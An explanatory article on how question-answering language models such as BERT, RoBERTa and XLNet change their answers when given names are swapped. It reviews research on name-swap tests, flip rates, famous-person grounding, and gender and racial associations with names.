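# Given names and bias in question-answering models

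## How question-answering models read names, and how a name swap tests them

A question-answering model is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. In reading comprehension, the program also receives a short passage and must draw its answer from it. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have found that such models sometimes change their answer when only a person's given name (first name) in the passage is changed. If a passage describes two invented people, one of whom missed a train, it should not matter whether that person is named Karen or Nancy. It has mattered for many models, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

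### From pretraining to an answer

Most of the experiments on names used models from 2019 to 2023, which were trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, is much the larger. *BERT*, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), described a model that many others followed. The Google team took about 3.3 billion words of English from books and Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the text units at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to restore them from the words on either side. A network that does this well has learned a lot of grammar, and also what kind of sentence a given name tends to appear in, since both help it fill the gaps.

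Fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of one task, such as question answering. This stage is much shorter than pretraining. According to Devlin and colleagues, about 30 minutes on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised processors, was enough to turn BERT into a question-answering model with near-human scores. Most of what such a model has learned about the names Donald or Nichelle therefore comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning may not change it.

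These models read text in units called tokens. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, far too few for every word and name to have its own, so a common name is often one token while a rarer name is split into several. Different models can split the same name differently. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, point out that "Nancy" is a single token for BERT but becomes "N" and "ancy" for RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT's design, and for GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI.

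The standard dataset of the period was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. About 13 percent of the answers are names of people. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the passage. The task is therefore extractive, meaning the model only has to locate the answer in the passage, not compose one.

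BERT does the pointing with two sets of scores. Once the network has processed the question and the passage together, it holds a list of numbers, a vector, for each token; call the vector for token *i* T_i. Fine-tuning adds just two further vectors, S for "start" and E for "end". The product S·T_i says how well token *i* would serve as the first word of the answer, and a standard formula turns these products into probabilities over the whole passage:

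P(start at *i*) = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_j exp(S·T_j)

The model scores each token as the possible end of the answer in the same way, using E. A span from token *i* to token *j* has the score S·T_i + E·T_j, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start.

A name affects the score through T_i. The vector for "Karen" starts as the token's own vector plus some information about its position, and the network then mixes in the surrounding text. Replacing "Karen" with "Nancy" changes the starting vector, so it usually changes the score a little. Suppose, with invented figures, that the right answer, Karen, has a total of 4.0 and the wrong one, Nancy, has 3.5. If a difference between the names shifts the gap by more than 0.5 in Nancy's favour, the model gives the wrong answer. The same shift would not change the answer if the passage gave Karen a much larger lead.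 The model's design does not ensure that it treats two names alike, so it has to learn to do so from training data, which may or may not be sufficient.

SQuAD's main measure is exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to one of the accepted answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. Another measure, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. In the original paper, people scored 77.0 percent on exact match and 86.8 on F1, losing points mostly because they disagreed about how many words to include. Models soon passed the human F1 score on version 1.1 of the dataset, by then put at 91.22. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates this to September 2018.

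### Shortcuts, and why a name should usually not matter

A model can outscore people on a question-answering test without reading as they do. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when shown a cow on a beach, because it relied heavily on the grass. Ordinary test questions cannot expose this kind of rule because they come from the same source as the training questions and contain the same cues.

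Reading comprehension models can also learn shortcuts. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a "when" question about a passage with only one date in it. A model can return the date without understanding anything else. They built paired versions of SQuAD questions, one with a shortcut and one without, and varied the mix in training. For an older model called BiDAF, the F1 score on the versions without shortcuts was 69 percent when training contained no shortcut questions and 55 percent when nine in ten were shortcut questions. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find shortcuts automatically by looking for surface patterns that appear consistently across examples but "are not logically necessary" for the task, a test that is also convenient to apply to names.

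A name can become such a pattern. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, suggest that a model might learn to pick Jack Higgins, a British novelist, whenever his name occurs in the passage and the question asks for an author. This rule would give the right answer to many questions, but it would fail when the passage mentioned Higgins and the question asked who wrote someone else's book.

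Sometimes the answer should depend on the name. An and Rudinger note that "What year was Adam Smith born?" and "What year was Bessie Smith born?" ought to get different answers (1723 and 1894), because each name refers to a real person. In a story about invented people, names usually just distinguish the characters, so any other name would do as well. But if the passage goes on to say "she", exchanging Karen and Kevin changes who "she" is likely to be, and a careful reader's answer may properly change. Experimenters therefore often pair names that records link to the same gender.

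### The name swap

A name swap is a test that changes or exchanges the names in a text and keeps everything else the same. It requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works as well on a chat model that writes out its answers as on a model that scores spans. Social scientists had already used name swaps to test employers, and language researchers first applied them to tasks other than question answering. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) replaced one person's name with another's in a large set of sentences and measured how much a model's score changed on average. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) included the swap among their "invariance tests", which change the input in ways that should not affect the output. They ran it on five systems that judge whether a message is positive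 or negative, three of them commercial products. Switching the names in messages to airlines changed the result in between 2.4 and 15.1 percent of cases, depending on the system.

Experimenters can produce many test cases with little effort by writing templates, which are fixed passages and questions with empty slots for names. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, brought the method to reading comprehension with templates that have two slots, so the names can be swapped. The following is an invented example.

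> NAME1 missed the last train home. NAME2 caught it with a minute to spare.
>
> Question: Who had to find another way home?

The answer is the person named in slot 1. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how a model treats the name Walter. The experimenter pairs Walter with four other names and asks the question twice for each pair. The answers in the table are made up.

| Other name | Answer with Walter in slot 1 | Answer with Walter in slot 2 | Flip? |
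|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | Walter (slot 1, right) | Kevin (slot 1, right) | No |
| Brian | Walter (slot 1, right) | Walter (slot 2, wrong) | Yes |
| Scott | Walter (slot 1, right) | Walter (slot 2, wrong) | Yes |
| Peter | Peter (slot 2, wrong) | Walter (slot 2, wrong) | No |

The row for Kevin shows correct behaviour, even though the model's answer changes from "Walter" to "Kevin". After the swap, Kevin is the man who missed the train, so the model has chosen the person in the same slot both times. In the rows for Brian and Scott, the model returns "Walter" both times, although the name now belongs to the other person in the passage. The test is designed to catch this failure, called a flip, in which exchanging the two names makes the model choose the person in the other slot. Two of the four pairs flip, so the flip rate is 50 percent.

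Per-slot accuracy is how often the model is right when a particular name is in a particular slot. With Walter in slot 1, the model is right three times out of four, or 75 percent. With Walter in slot 2, it is right once out of four, or 25 percent. Unlike the flip rate, this 50-point gap has a direction. The model picks Walter too readily, which raises its accuracy when Walter is the answer and lowers it when he is not.

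For each pair, let *a* be 1 if the model is right with Walter in slot 1 and 0 if it is wrong, and let *b* be the same for slot 2. If the model always names one of the two people, a pair flips exactly when *a* and *b* differ. The flip rate is then the average of |*a* − *b*|, and the gap in accuracy is the average of *a* − *b*. The flip rate is therefore never smaller than the size of the gap, but it can be much larger, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. If the model had answered "Scott" both times in the third row, for example, the flip rate would still be 50 percent, but Walter's accuracy would be 50 percent in either slot and the gap would be zero.

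In Peter's row, the model is wrong both times but does not flip, because it picks the second person mentioned each time. This is a reading error unrelated to the names.

### Three measures that can disagree

Flips, or changes of answer when a name is swapped, are the easiest thing to measure because they require no answer key. An experimenter only has to compare the model's answers before and after the swap. But without an answer key, flip counts don't distinguish an accurate model from one that is consistently wrong.

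Measuring accuracy does require an answer key, and the key has to change with the names, so that "Walter" is the accepted answer in one order and "Kevin" in the other. Yan and colleagues measured exact match this way. They replaced the name in the answer throughout the passage, the question and the key, then counted how many more questions the model got wrong. This measure bears most directly on whether people with certain names get worse service, which the flip rate does not measure.

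The remaining measure is which name a model prefers when the passage gives no answer. Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, built passages such as "Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer" and asked who was a hunter. The text favours neither name, so a consistent preference for one suggests an association in the model. The test has no human-supplied correct answers, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes, so a result on it cannot count as a loss of accuracy. Asking a question with the names in only one order reveals little, because the order can change the scores. In the hunter example, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on SQuAD gave Gerald a score of 0.26 when his name came first and 0.54 when it came second. Li and colleagues therefore averaged over both orders, among other corrections.

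The result of a name swap can also depend on whether the model is able to leave a question unanswered. Version 1.1 of SQuAD contains only questions with answers, so a model fine-tuned on it always selects a span from the passage. Version 2.0 added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions, and Devlin and colleagues gave BERT a "no answer" option for it. BERT selects this option unless the best span's score is higher by a set margin. A model with that option can return "no answer" when asked who the hunter was. It may still have the association, but a test that looks only at final answers would miss it.

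### Three explanations

One explanation for why a name affects a model's answers, proposed with the 2020 name-swap experiment, is that the model associates the name with a famous person, so what it has learned about Donald Trump affects its answers about any Donald. Another is that the name signals a social group, such as women or Black Americans, and the model's associations with that group influence the answer. The third is that the model handles the name poorly because it was rare in the training text or is split into several tokens.

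More than one of these accounts can be true of the same model, or even of the same name. They are hard to separate because the properties they rely on are correlated. An and Rudinger examined 5,748 given names from American voter files and found that BERT was more likely to represent a name as a single token if most people with that name were White, or if most were men. When a model treats Nichelle differently from Nancy, the group associated with each name and its spelling may both contribute.

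## The view that a name calls up a famous person

Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2020 that language models often treat a bare given name as a reference to a particular well-known person. They called this grounding. For example, a model may link a character named Donald in a story about a missed train to Donald Trump, even though nothing in the story suggests him.

If this view is right, names with one very famous bearer should cause the most errors, and the wrong answers should fit that person's reputation. The evidence for this is strong in models that generate text but much weaker in models that answer questions about a passage.

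### Two earlier studies of famous people

The argument drew on two papers from the year before. For *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, three Google researchers took 1,000 online comments from each of four collections and replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. They then ran a model that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 and another that scores sentiment from −1 to 1. For an average comment, the highest and lowest toxicity scores were a little over 0.10 apart, and the sentiment scores were 0.36 to 0.42 apart. Changing the name could alter roughly 10 to 40 percent of the "toxic" labels, depending on how high a score had to be to count as toxic. The names of politicians and actors raised the toxicity score more than those of musicians and athletes did.

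The researchers accepted that some names should affect the score. For example, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores. Their examples also include names that identify a particular person. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 for toxicity and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. The difference is strange, but a model that associates "Justin Timberlake" with the singer is at least linking the name to the right person. Treating every Justin as Timberlake would be a further mistake.

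Field and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, studied the vectors that BERT and an earlier model, ELMo, produce for a person's name in a text. They converted each vector into a score for how powerful the person seems, calibrating the scores with a lexicon of more than 20,000 rated words. One test used newspaper articles about allegations of sexual harassment against the comedian Aziz Ansari. Human annotators had ranked the people in these articles by how powerful they seemed. For pairs of these people, BERT's scores agreed with the annotators about who was more powerful 41.8 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

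Field and Tsvetkov then hid the name from BERT, so that the vector could reflect only the surrounding words. Agreement rose to 49.6 percent, or from 49.3 to 59.0 percent when they computed the scores differently. Hiding the word had made the scores worse for ordinary vocabulary, so the names in particular seem to have hurt the scores here. They attributed this to BERT having absorbed an older picture of these people. Most of its training text would presumably present a man like the film producer Harvey Weinstein as powerful, whereas articles about the #MeToo movement describe such men losing their power.

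None of this shows that a model's associations with one Donald affect how it treats another. Shwartz and colleagues cite Field and Tsvetkov for the claim that associations often transfer between people who share a given name, but Field and Tsvetkov were more tentative. They found that ELMo gave Theresa May, Janet Yellen and Angela Merkel lower power scores than similarly ranked men, and they noted in a footnote that other people with the same first names may have biased the result. They did not test this, so the question was still open in 2020.

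### Predicting the surname

The most direct of the four experiments by Shwartz and colleagues used models that generate text one word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word. If a model gives "Trump" a very high probability after "Donald", it is in effect treating the name as a reference to Trump.

They gave each model four kinds of prompt, all ending in a given name. One was just the name, and the others began "A new report from CNN says that", "A newly published biography of" and "I want to introduce you to my best friend,". The table shows the most likely next word, with its probability in percent, for GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The rank is the name's popularity in the 1990 US census.

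| Given name | Rank | Name only | News | Biography | Best friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | 15 | Trump, 70.8 | Trump, 99.0 | Trump, 93.2 | Trump, 34.1 |
| Hillary | 788 | Clinton, 80.9 | Clinton, 91.6 | Clinton, 82.9 | Clinton, 46.5 |
| Bernie | 757 | Sanders, 66.8 | Sanders, 95.9 | Sanders, 84.8 | Sanders, 24.9 |
| Marco | 363 | Rubio, 15.2 | Rubio, 98.1 | Polo, 68.4 | no surname |
| Elizabeth | 5 | a comma, 4.7 | Warren, 90.1 | Taylor, 17.1 | no surname |
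| Robert | 3 | the initial B, 2.1 | Mueller, 82.2 | the initial F, 13.5 | no surname |

The news column is not evidence of a fault, because a CNN report of that period that mentioned a Donald very probably did mean Trump, and a good text generator should predict that. The "best friend" prompt is a better test, because people introduce friends called Donald who are not Donald Trump. The model still gave "Trump" about a one in three chance after "Donald", and "Clinton" almost a one in two chance after "Hillary".

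The same name can call up different people. For Marco, the model chose the senator Marco Rubio in the news prompt and the explorer Marco Polo in the biography prompt. Grounding therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on the name. This matters for reading comprehension because the passage supplies a lot of that text.

How common a name is also seems to matter. Hillary and Bernie are rare, so one politician can account for a large share of a model's training text about people with those names. Robert is very common, and many well-known people have the name. When GPT2-XL was given only "Robert", its most likely continuation was the start of "Robert B. Reich", the name of a former US labour secretary, but the probability was only 2.1 percent. Donald is also common, but Trump had about 2.8 million mentions in the count of 2018 news coverage that the researchers used, compared with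 374,000 for Hillary Clinton.

They also compared models trained on different texts. For each model, they counted how often the most likely continuation was the famous person's surname, separately for people in the news and for prominent historical figures. The results for three of the models, averaged over the four prompts, were as follows.

| Model | Main training text | People in the news | People from history |
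|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Web pages, without Wikipedia | 44.7% | 33.6% |
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia | 15.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT | Fiction | 5.3% | 17.2% |

This is roughly what the grounding account predicts. A model trained on a lot of news completes the names of newsmakers, and one trained on an encyclopedia does better with historical figures. But the type of text can't fully explain the results. XLNet, another model whose training text came mainly from the web, completed only 13.7 percent of the newsmakers' names in its smaller version and 21.5 percent in its larger one. Model size also matters. Given only the first name, the smallest GPT-2 model supplied the newsmaker's surname in 22.5 percent of cases and the largest in 50.7 percent.

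The counting method gives a most likely word with a probability of 2.1 percent the same weight as one with 99 percent, so some of the successes it counts are marginal. However, Shwartz and colleagues regard surname prediction as a lower bound on grounding. A writer may refer to Hillary Clinton just as "Hillary", and a model that continues in the same way has grounded the name without producing "Clinton".

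### Text that a name sets off

Two further experiments examined longer passages of generated text. The researchers took the 100 most frequent male and female names in the United States and added the first names of people in the news. For each name, they had every model write 50 continuations of "[NAME] is a", each 150 tokens long. They then removed the name and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two names a text had started with. The classifier should do little better than guess if a model writes about an arbitrary person each time, but it should do well if, for example, "Bernie" keeps producing text about Bernie Sanders.

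The measure is a classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of texts it assigns to a name that belong there with the share of that name's texts it finds. Guessing between two names would give about 0.5. For GPT2-XL, the mean over all names was 0.549, but Bernie reached 0.966, Donald 0.922 and Hillary 0.869. The reason is obvious from the texts, which can describe the famous politician with that name. One continuation from the smallest GPT-2 model begins "Bernie is a progressive who would advocate for a $15 minimum wage".

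The other names at the top of the list fit this view less well. Virginia scored 0.767 and Irma 0.739. Virginia is also a state and Irma was a widely reported hurricane, and Shwartz and colleagues suggest that these other meanings made the texts recognisable. For GPT, which was trained mostly on fiction, the most recognisable name in the main experiment was Philip, at 0.739, and no politician stood out. But when the researchers changed the length of the texts or the method of choosing words, Barack came first for GPT in all three variations, with scores between 0.816 and 0.981, so the effect persisted for this distinctive name despite the training on fiction.

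In the remaining experiment on generated text, an automatic sentiment analyser scored each continuation for negativity, and the researchers averaged the scores for each name. Donald's average in GPT2-XL was 0.546, well above the mean of 0.331 for all names (standard deviation 0.077). Hillary was among the ten most negative names in all four sizes of GPT-2.

But the most negative name in GPT2-XL was Alice, at 0.620, and the researchers list no famous Alice. They also list no famous Judy or Betty, though both names were in the model's top ten. Donald is not in the top ten for GPT2-large. Fame may well explain why text about Donald is negative, but it doesn't explain the ranking as a whole.

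The sentiment analyser is another possible source of error. The 2019 Google study found that a sentiment model's scores can depend on which famous person a sentence mentions. The analyser used in 2020 was different, but if it had a similar weakness, some of the negativity attached to "Donald" would come from how it scored words such as "Trump" rather than from what GPT-2 wrote about him. This doesn't affect the surname results, which involve no second model.

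### Exchanging names in a passage

The experiment that bears on question answering used 26 two-name templates. Shwartz and colleagues filled them with pairs of names of the same gender and put them to versions of RoBERTa and XLNet fine-tuned on SQuAD. They then exchanged the names and counted flips. Average flip rates ranged from 7.3 percent for XLNet-base to 15.7 percent for RoBERTa-base. (They also tested models with different fine-tuning, some of which flipped far less often.)

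In one template, the first person is good with technology and the second identifies as a Luddite, someone who dislikes or distrusts new technology. The question is which of them is more likely to use a personal server for email. The sensible answer is the first person, whatever their name is.

Hillary is a particularly useful name for this template. Hillary Clinton used a private email server while she was US Secretary of State, and the press covered this heavily during her 2016 presidential campaign. A model trained on news from those years would have encountered "Hillary", "email" and "server" together many times. That association agrees with the passage when Hillary is in the first slot, but points to the Luddite when she is in the second. A model that grounds the name should therefore be more accurate when Hillary is in the first slot, and many pairs containing her name should flip.

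The passage also allows for such an effect because it never states that the technology enthusiast has a server. The model has to infer this from what such people tend to do, so the right answer may have only a small lead over the alternatives.

Across all 26 templates, Hillary had the highest flip rate in RoBERTa-large, at 34.6 percent, compared with an average of 9.8 percent. Meghan and Barack were also in the top five, at 18.4 and 17.9 percent. All three are uncommon names with one bearer who was constantly in the news, so they should rank high if the model associates names with famous people.

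The flips were also concentrated in a few templates. In RoBERTa-large, the five most affected templates had an average flip rate of 31.2 percent. If all 26 templates count equally, those five accounted for about three-fifths of the flips, and the other 21 averaged a little under 5 percent. Grounding would help explain this, since a name's association with email should matter only in a question about something like email. But five difficult or ambiguous templates could produce the same pattern even if the names didn't call up famous people.

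### How well the flips support the explanation

A flip is indirect evidence that a name calls up a famous person. When RoBERTa chooses Hillary in both versions of a passage, the output is only "Hillary", so the experimenter has to work out why. The evidence is more direct when GPT2-XL continues "Donald" with "Trump", because the surname identifies the person.

Some flips may happen because the model cannot reliably work out the answer from the passage. RoBERTa-base scored 91.2 on SQuAD but only 49.6 percent on the templates, about what it would get by choosing between the two people at random. A model with no clear preference for either person can change its answer because of a trivial difference between two names, even if it associates neither name with anyone.

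The published scores can be used to roughly estimate how much of each model's error involved the names. A flipped pair has one wrong answer out of two, so flips add half their rate to the error rate. The remaining errors come from pairs that the model got wrong in both orders. The last column of the table shows the estimates, which assume that the template score is the share of right answers and that the model always chose one of the two people.

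| Model | Score on SQuAD (F1) | Score on templates | Flip rate | Pairs wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 91.2 | 49.6 | 15.7% | about 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.4 | 82.2 | 9.8% | about 13% |
| XLNet-base | 90.3 | 54.5 | 7.3% | about 42% |
| XLNet-large | 93.4 | 82.9 | 14.8% | about 10% |

RoBERTa-base was wrong about half the time, but flips account for only about 8 of those 50 percentage points, so most of its errors had nothing to do with the positions of the names. XLNet-base was almost as inaccurate on the templates but flipped the least, so low accuracy does not automatically produce flips. XLNet-large was the most accurate but flipped nearly as often as RoBERTa-base. Flips account for over two-fifths of its errors, so it is hard to dismiss them as a by-product of general inaccuracy.

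The names do matter in the larger models, but it is harder to say whether fame is the reason, because some ordinary names also rank high. In RoBERTa-large, Emily came second, at 19.6 percent, and Christopher fourth, at 18.2 percent. In XLNet-large, the top five were Emily, Irma, Thomas, Jennifer and Christine, with rates from 19.0 to 23.2 percent, so neither Hillary nor Donald was among them. Donald, which had striking results in GPT-2, made the top five in only one of the four models in the table, XLNet-base.

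These names have famous bearers too. The researchers' lists include Christopher Columbus, Thomas Edison and Christine Blasey Ford, who testified against the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh in 2018, and Emily could call up the poet Emily Dickinson. But nearly every common name has a famous bearer, so this explanation would have fitted whichever names came top, and the ones that did give it little support. Wrong answers that matched what the famous person did, as with Hillary and the email server, would support it more. An average over 26 templates on different subjects can't show such a match.

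The two experiments also mostly used different models. The surname results came from models that generate text, and RoBERTa was not one of them. XLNet is the only model family in both experiments, and its two results do not fit together especially well. Given only a newsmaker's first name, XLNet-large supplied the right surname in just 11.3 percent of cases, far less often than GPT2-XL, although its flip rate was high. A model can have associations with Hillary Clinton without ranking "Clinton" as the most likely next word. But the clearest evidence of grounding comes from different models than the clearest evidence of flips, and the case for connecting them rests largely on a few names such as Hillary.

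### Can an association override a passage?

Even if a model connects Hillary with Clinton, one might expect it to answer from the passage it is given. Søgaard (2021), in *Locke's Holiday*, tested how well question-answering models do this when a passage conflicts with common beliefs. In one example, the passage was "Washington is a number. Boston is a city" and the question was "What is Washington?" Two of the systems he tested answered "a city".

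In another example, closer to the subject of given names, the passage describes Jesus as a cauliflower's son and someone called Tina as the son of God, and the question is whose son Jesus is. One system, a version of the older model BiDAF that used ELMo's vectors, answered "God", which is correct for the famous Jesus but not for the one in the passage.

Søgaard collected three human answers to each of 20 hand-written examples, and none of the 60 was wrong. He then turned the examples into templates and filled them with other words to make AUTO-LOCKE, a set of 11,699 questions. A system based on RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 86.5 percent of questions in SQuAD 2.0 but to 26.7 percent in AUTO-LOCKE. Another system, NAQANet, fell from 80.9 to 9.6 percent.

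The passages contained words similar to the subject of the question, which might have distracted the models. Søgaard tested this by using random words for one template. NAQANet's score rose only from 15 to 21 percent, and he concluded that the main problem was the conflict with common beliefs.

The check doesn't fully support that conclusion. One random example was "Bondsman is a winning post. Megillah is a giantism." When asked what a bondsman is, NAQANet answered "Megillah". Nobody believes that a bondsman is a megillah (a long, complicated story), so this mistake looks more like trouble with a bizarre sentence than a belief overriding the text. Separating the two explanations would require sentences with the same structure that agree with common beliefs. Still, the Washington and Jesus examples make it plausible that an association can override a very short passage. They don't show how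 often a given name has this effect in a passage that makes ordinary sense.

### How models recognise known people

Later researchers have looked inside the models for recognition of known people. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal vectors into many individual signals. They repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some signals were active almost only when the text mentioned a basketball player, film, city or song the model could recall facts about. Others were active for those it did not know. "Michael Jordan" activated a "known" signal, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an "unknown" one.

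These signals affect the model's behavior. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smallest Gemma 2 model, it refused to answer almost every question in a test set. The "known" signal made the later parts of the model that retrieve facts about a person attend more to the name. A name could plausibly call up everything a model has learned about the person in this way.

But Ferrando and colleagues measured the signals at the last token of the whole name, after the surname. The model recognised "Michael Jordan" but not "Michael Joordan", though they share a given name. So "Michael" alone was not enough, as expected for such a common name, but "Donald" or "Hillary" might be.

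Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, traced recognition to single neurons. They searched seven models for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place, using 200 well-known examples. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, where 99 percent of the best candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. Reversing and amplifying the output of the neuron for Barack Obama cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123 but barely changed its score for Donald Trump.

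The researchers also ran the test in reverse, replacing the name in a question with the letter X and activating the neuron for the missing person or place. The right answer then appeared among the five most likely next tokens in 63.3 percent of 109 cases, all of which the model could answer when given the name. Activating the wrong neuron produced the right answer in only 1.8 percent of cases. Only 131 of the 200 neurons passed the researchers' checks, and results were weaker in the other models.

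One neuron can make a whole set of facts about a person available, which would give an account of grounding a simple mechanism. But the account would also require that neuron to respond to "Donald" in a story about somebody else. The prompts that Yona and colleagues used to find the neurons contained full names, as in "The role of Donald Trump". An informal forum post, *entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, describes a case in which the full name was needed. "Mary Mallon", the name of the cook remembered as Typhoid Mary, changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers about an invented disease outbreak, but the effect disappeared when the author altered either part of the name.

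Models can also use context to tell apart people or places that share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined five models, including GPT-2. In Llama-2 7B, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start of processing and clearly separate by the eighth layer. The same process could in principle separate an invented Donald from Trump, but this may be harder. Each name in the study's data referred to a real person, place or organisation that occurred several times, whereas an invented Donald gives the model no alternative identity to match to the name.

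A model can recall famous people with a particular name when asked. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method for guessing nationality in which the model first lists real, famous people with the same or a similar name, including those who share only the given name, and states where they come from. Because the instructions require this recall, the method is not evidence that models do it unprompted in the middle of a story. It does show how the effects of fame and social group can be hard to separate, since a model might associate a name with a country because it associates the name with a famous person from there.

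### Names that the experiments left out

Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their work. They tested only English-language models. Their common names were mostly stereotypically white and Western, and both lists of famous people contained more men than women. The surname experiment required the given name to come first, which excluded names in the usual Chinese and Korean order. Their sources also treated gender as binary.

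They did not test very uncommon names, and they noted that any problem with such names would disproportionately affect minority groups. This omission is serious for the explanation as well as for fairness. If names without a famous bearer also change a model's answers, something other than grounding must be causing the change, at least for those names.

The paper's appendix hints that a name can lead to negative text without calling up a famous person. It repeats the sentiment experiment with texts of different lengths and includes some names absent from the main lists. With texts of 300 tokens, the most negative name in Transformer-XL was Lakisha, which is most common among Black American women. It scored 0.325, while the next name scored 0.218 and the mean was 0.102. Lakisha was also the most negative name with texts of 75 tokens, and no obvious celebrity explains these results.

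## The view that a name signals a social group

The negative text that Transformer-XL generated about Lakisha may reflect associations with Black American women in general. A model may infer gender, race or ethnicity from a given name and answer based on stereotypes.

If a name signals a social group, a model should treat names from the same group alike, and the differences between groups should match stereotypes people hold. The evidence on gender fits both predictions fairly well. The evidence on race and ethnicity is harder to interpret, partly because names linked to minority groups also tend to be rarer.

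### Gender in a model's vectors

A model can treat names differently by social group only if something in its vectors distinguishes one group's names from another's. An, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this for BERT in *SODAPOP*. They chose 622 names that American records link closely to one gender and to one of four groups: African American, European American, Asian or Hispanic. They placed the names in sentences, averaged BERT's vectors for each name, and trained a simple classifier on 414 of the names to predict gender. It correctly classified 85.6 percent of the other 208 names, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

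BERT could learn this in pretraining, because "Jennifer" tends to occur near "she" and "her". But the result shows only that the information is available. A question-answering model might not use it, so the view needs evidence from the model's answers.

### Two errors that hide an association

Li and colleagues looked for that evidence with underspecified questions. In the gender templates, one person visits another, writes to them, sits near them or lives in the same city, and the question asks which of the two had a certain occupation.

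The order of the names can distort the raw scores, and so can a model's failure to register negation. A model may give the same name whether the question is who was a hunter or who can never be one, in which case its answer doesn't show which name it associates with hunters. The table lists all the published scores for the Gerald and Jennifer example, from the base version of RoBERTa.

| Question | First in the passage | Gerald | Jennifer |
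|---|---|---|---|
| Who was a hunter? | Gerald | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Who was a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Gerald | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both errors appear here. The model picks whoever comes second in the passage as the hunter. When Gerald comes first, it picks Jennifer both as the hunter and as the person who can never be a hunter.

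To remove these effects, Li and colleagues average a name's score over the two orders and then subtract its average score on the negated question. If S is the score the model gives a name, the measure for Gerald is:

B(Gerald) = average S for "was a hunter" − average S for "can never be a hunter"

This gives (0.26 + 0.54)/2 − (0.35 + 0.12)/2, or about 0.16. The same calculation for Jennifer gives 0.59 − 0.74 = −0.15. The comparative score is half the difference between the two:

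C = ½ [B(Gerald) − B(Jennifer)] ≈ 0.16

A positive value means the model associates the occupation more with Gerald. The paper gives 0.31 for this example, which is the difference before the halving required by its definition. The direction is the same either way.

The subtraction is needed to show that the model connects hunting more with Gerald than with Jennifer. Averaging over the two orders would still make Jennifer seem the preferred hunter, because her average score as the hunter is 0.59 and Gerald's is 0.40. But the model gives Jennifer high scores in general, and even higher ones when the question is who can never hunt.

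This also means that a positive score need not correspond to a stereotyped answer. For the hunter question, this model would output "Jennifer" with the names in one order and "Gerald" with them in the other. The association shifts the scores, but in this example the order of the names determines the output.

### Occupations and gendered names

The full gender test used the 70 most common names for each gender in US records, 70 occupations and four templates. Pairing every woman's name with every man's in every occupation and template gives about 1.4 million examples. Li and colleagues ran these examples on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and on DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. They tested each model after pretraining alone, after fine-tuning on SQuAD, and after fine-tuning on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN news articles.

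These are the occupations most strongly associated with each gender in the SQuAD models. The figures are comparative scores averaged over names and templates, and a positive score means the models favour the gender in the column heading.

| Model | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | model −0.01, teacher −0.02, journalist −0.02 | driver 0.06, architect 0.06, manager 0.06 |
| BERT-base | nurse 0.24, attendant 0.23, model 0.22 | lifeguard 0.11, senator 0.11, entrepreneur 0.10 |
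| BERT-large | secretary 0.41, dancer 0.38, nurse 0.35 | politician 0.32, bodyguard 0.29, entrepreneur 0.29 |
| RoBERTa-base | babysitter 0.07, nurse 0.07, model 0.05 | doctor 0.33, architect 0.33, firefighter 0.32 |
| RoBERTa-large | babysitter 0.35, nurse 0.33, secretary 0.30 | guitar player 0.32, plumber 0.30, hunter 0.26 |

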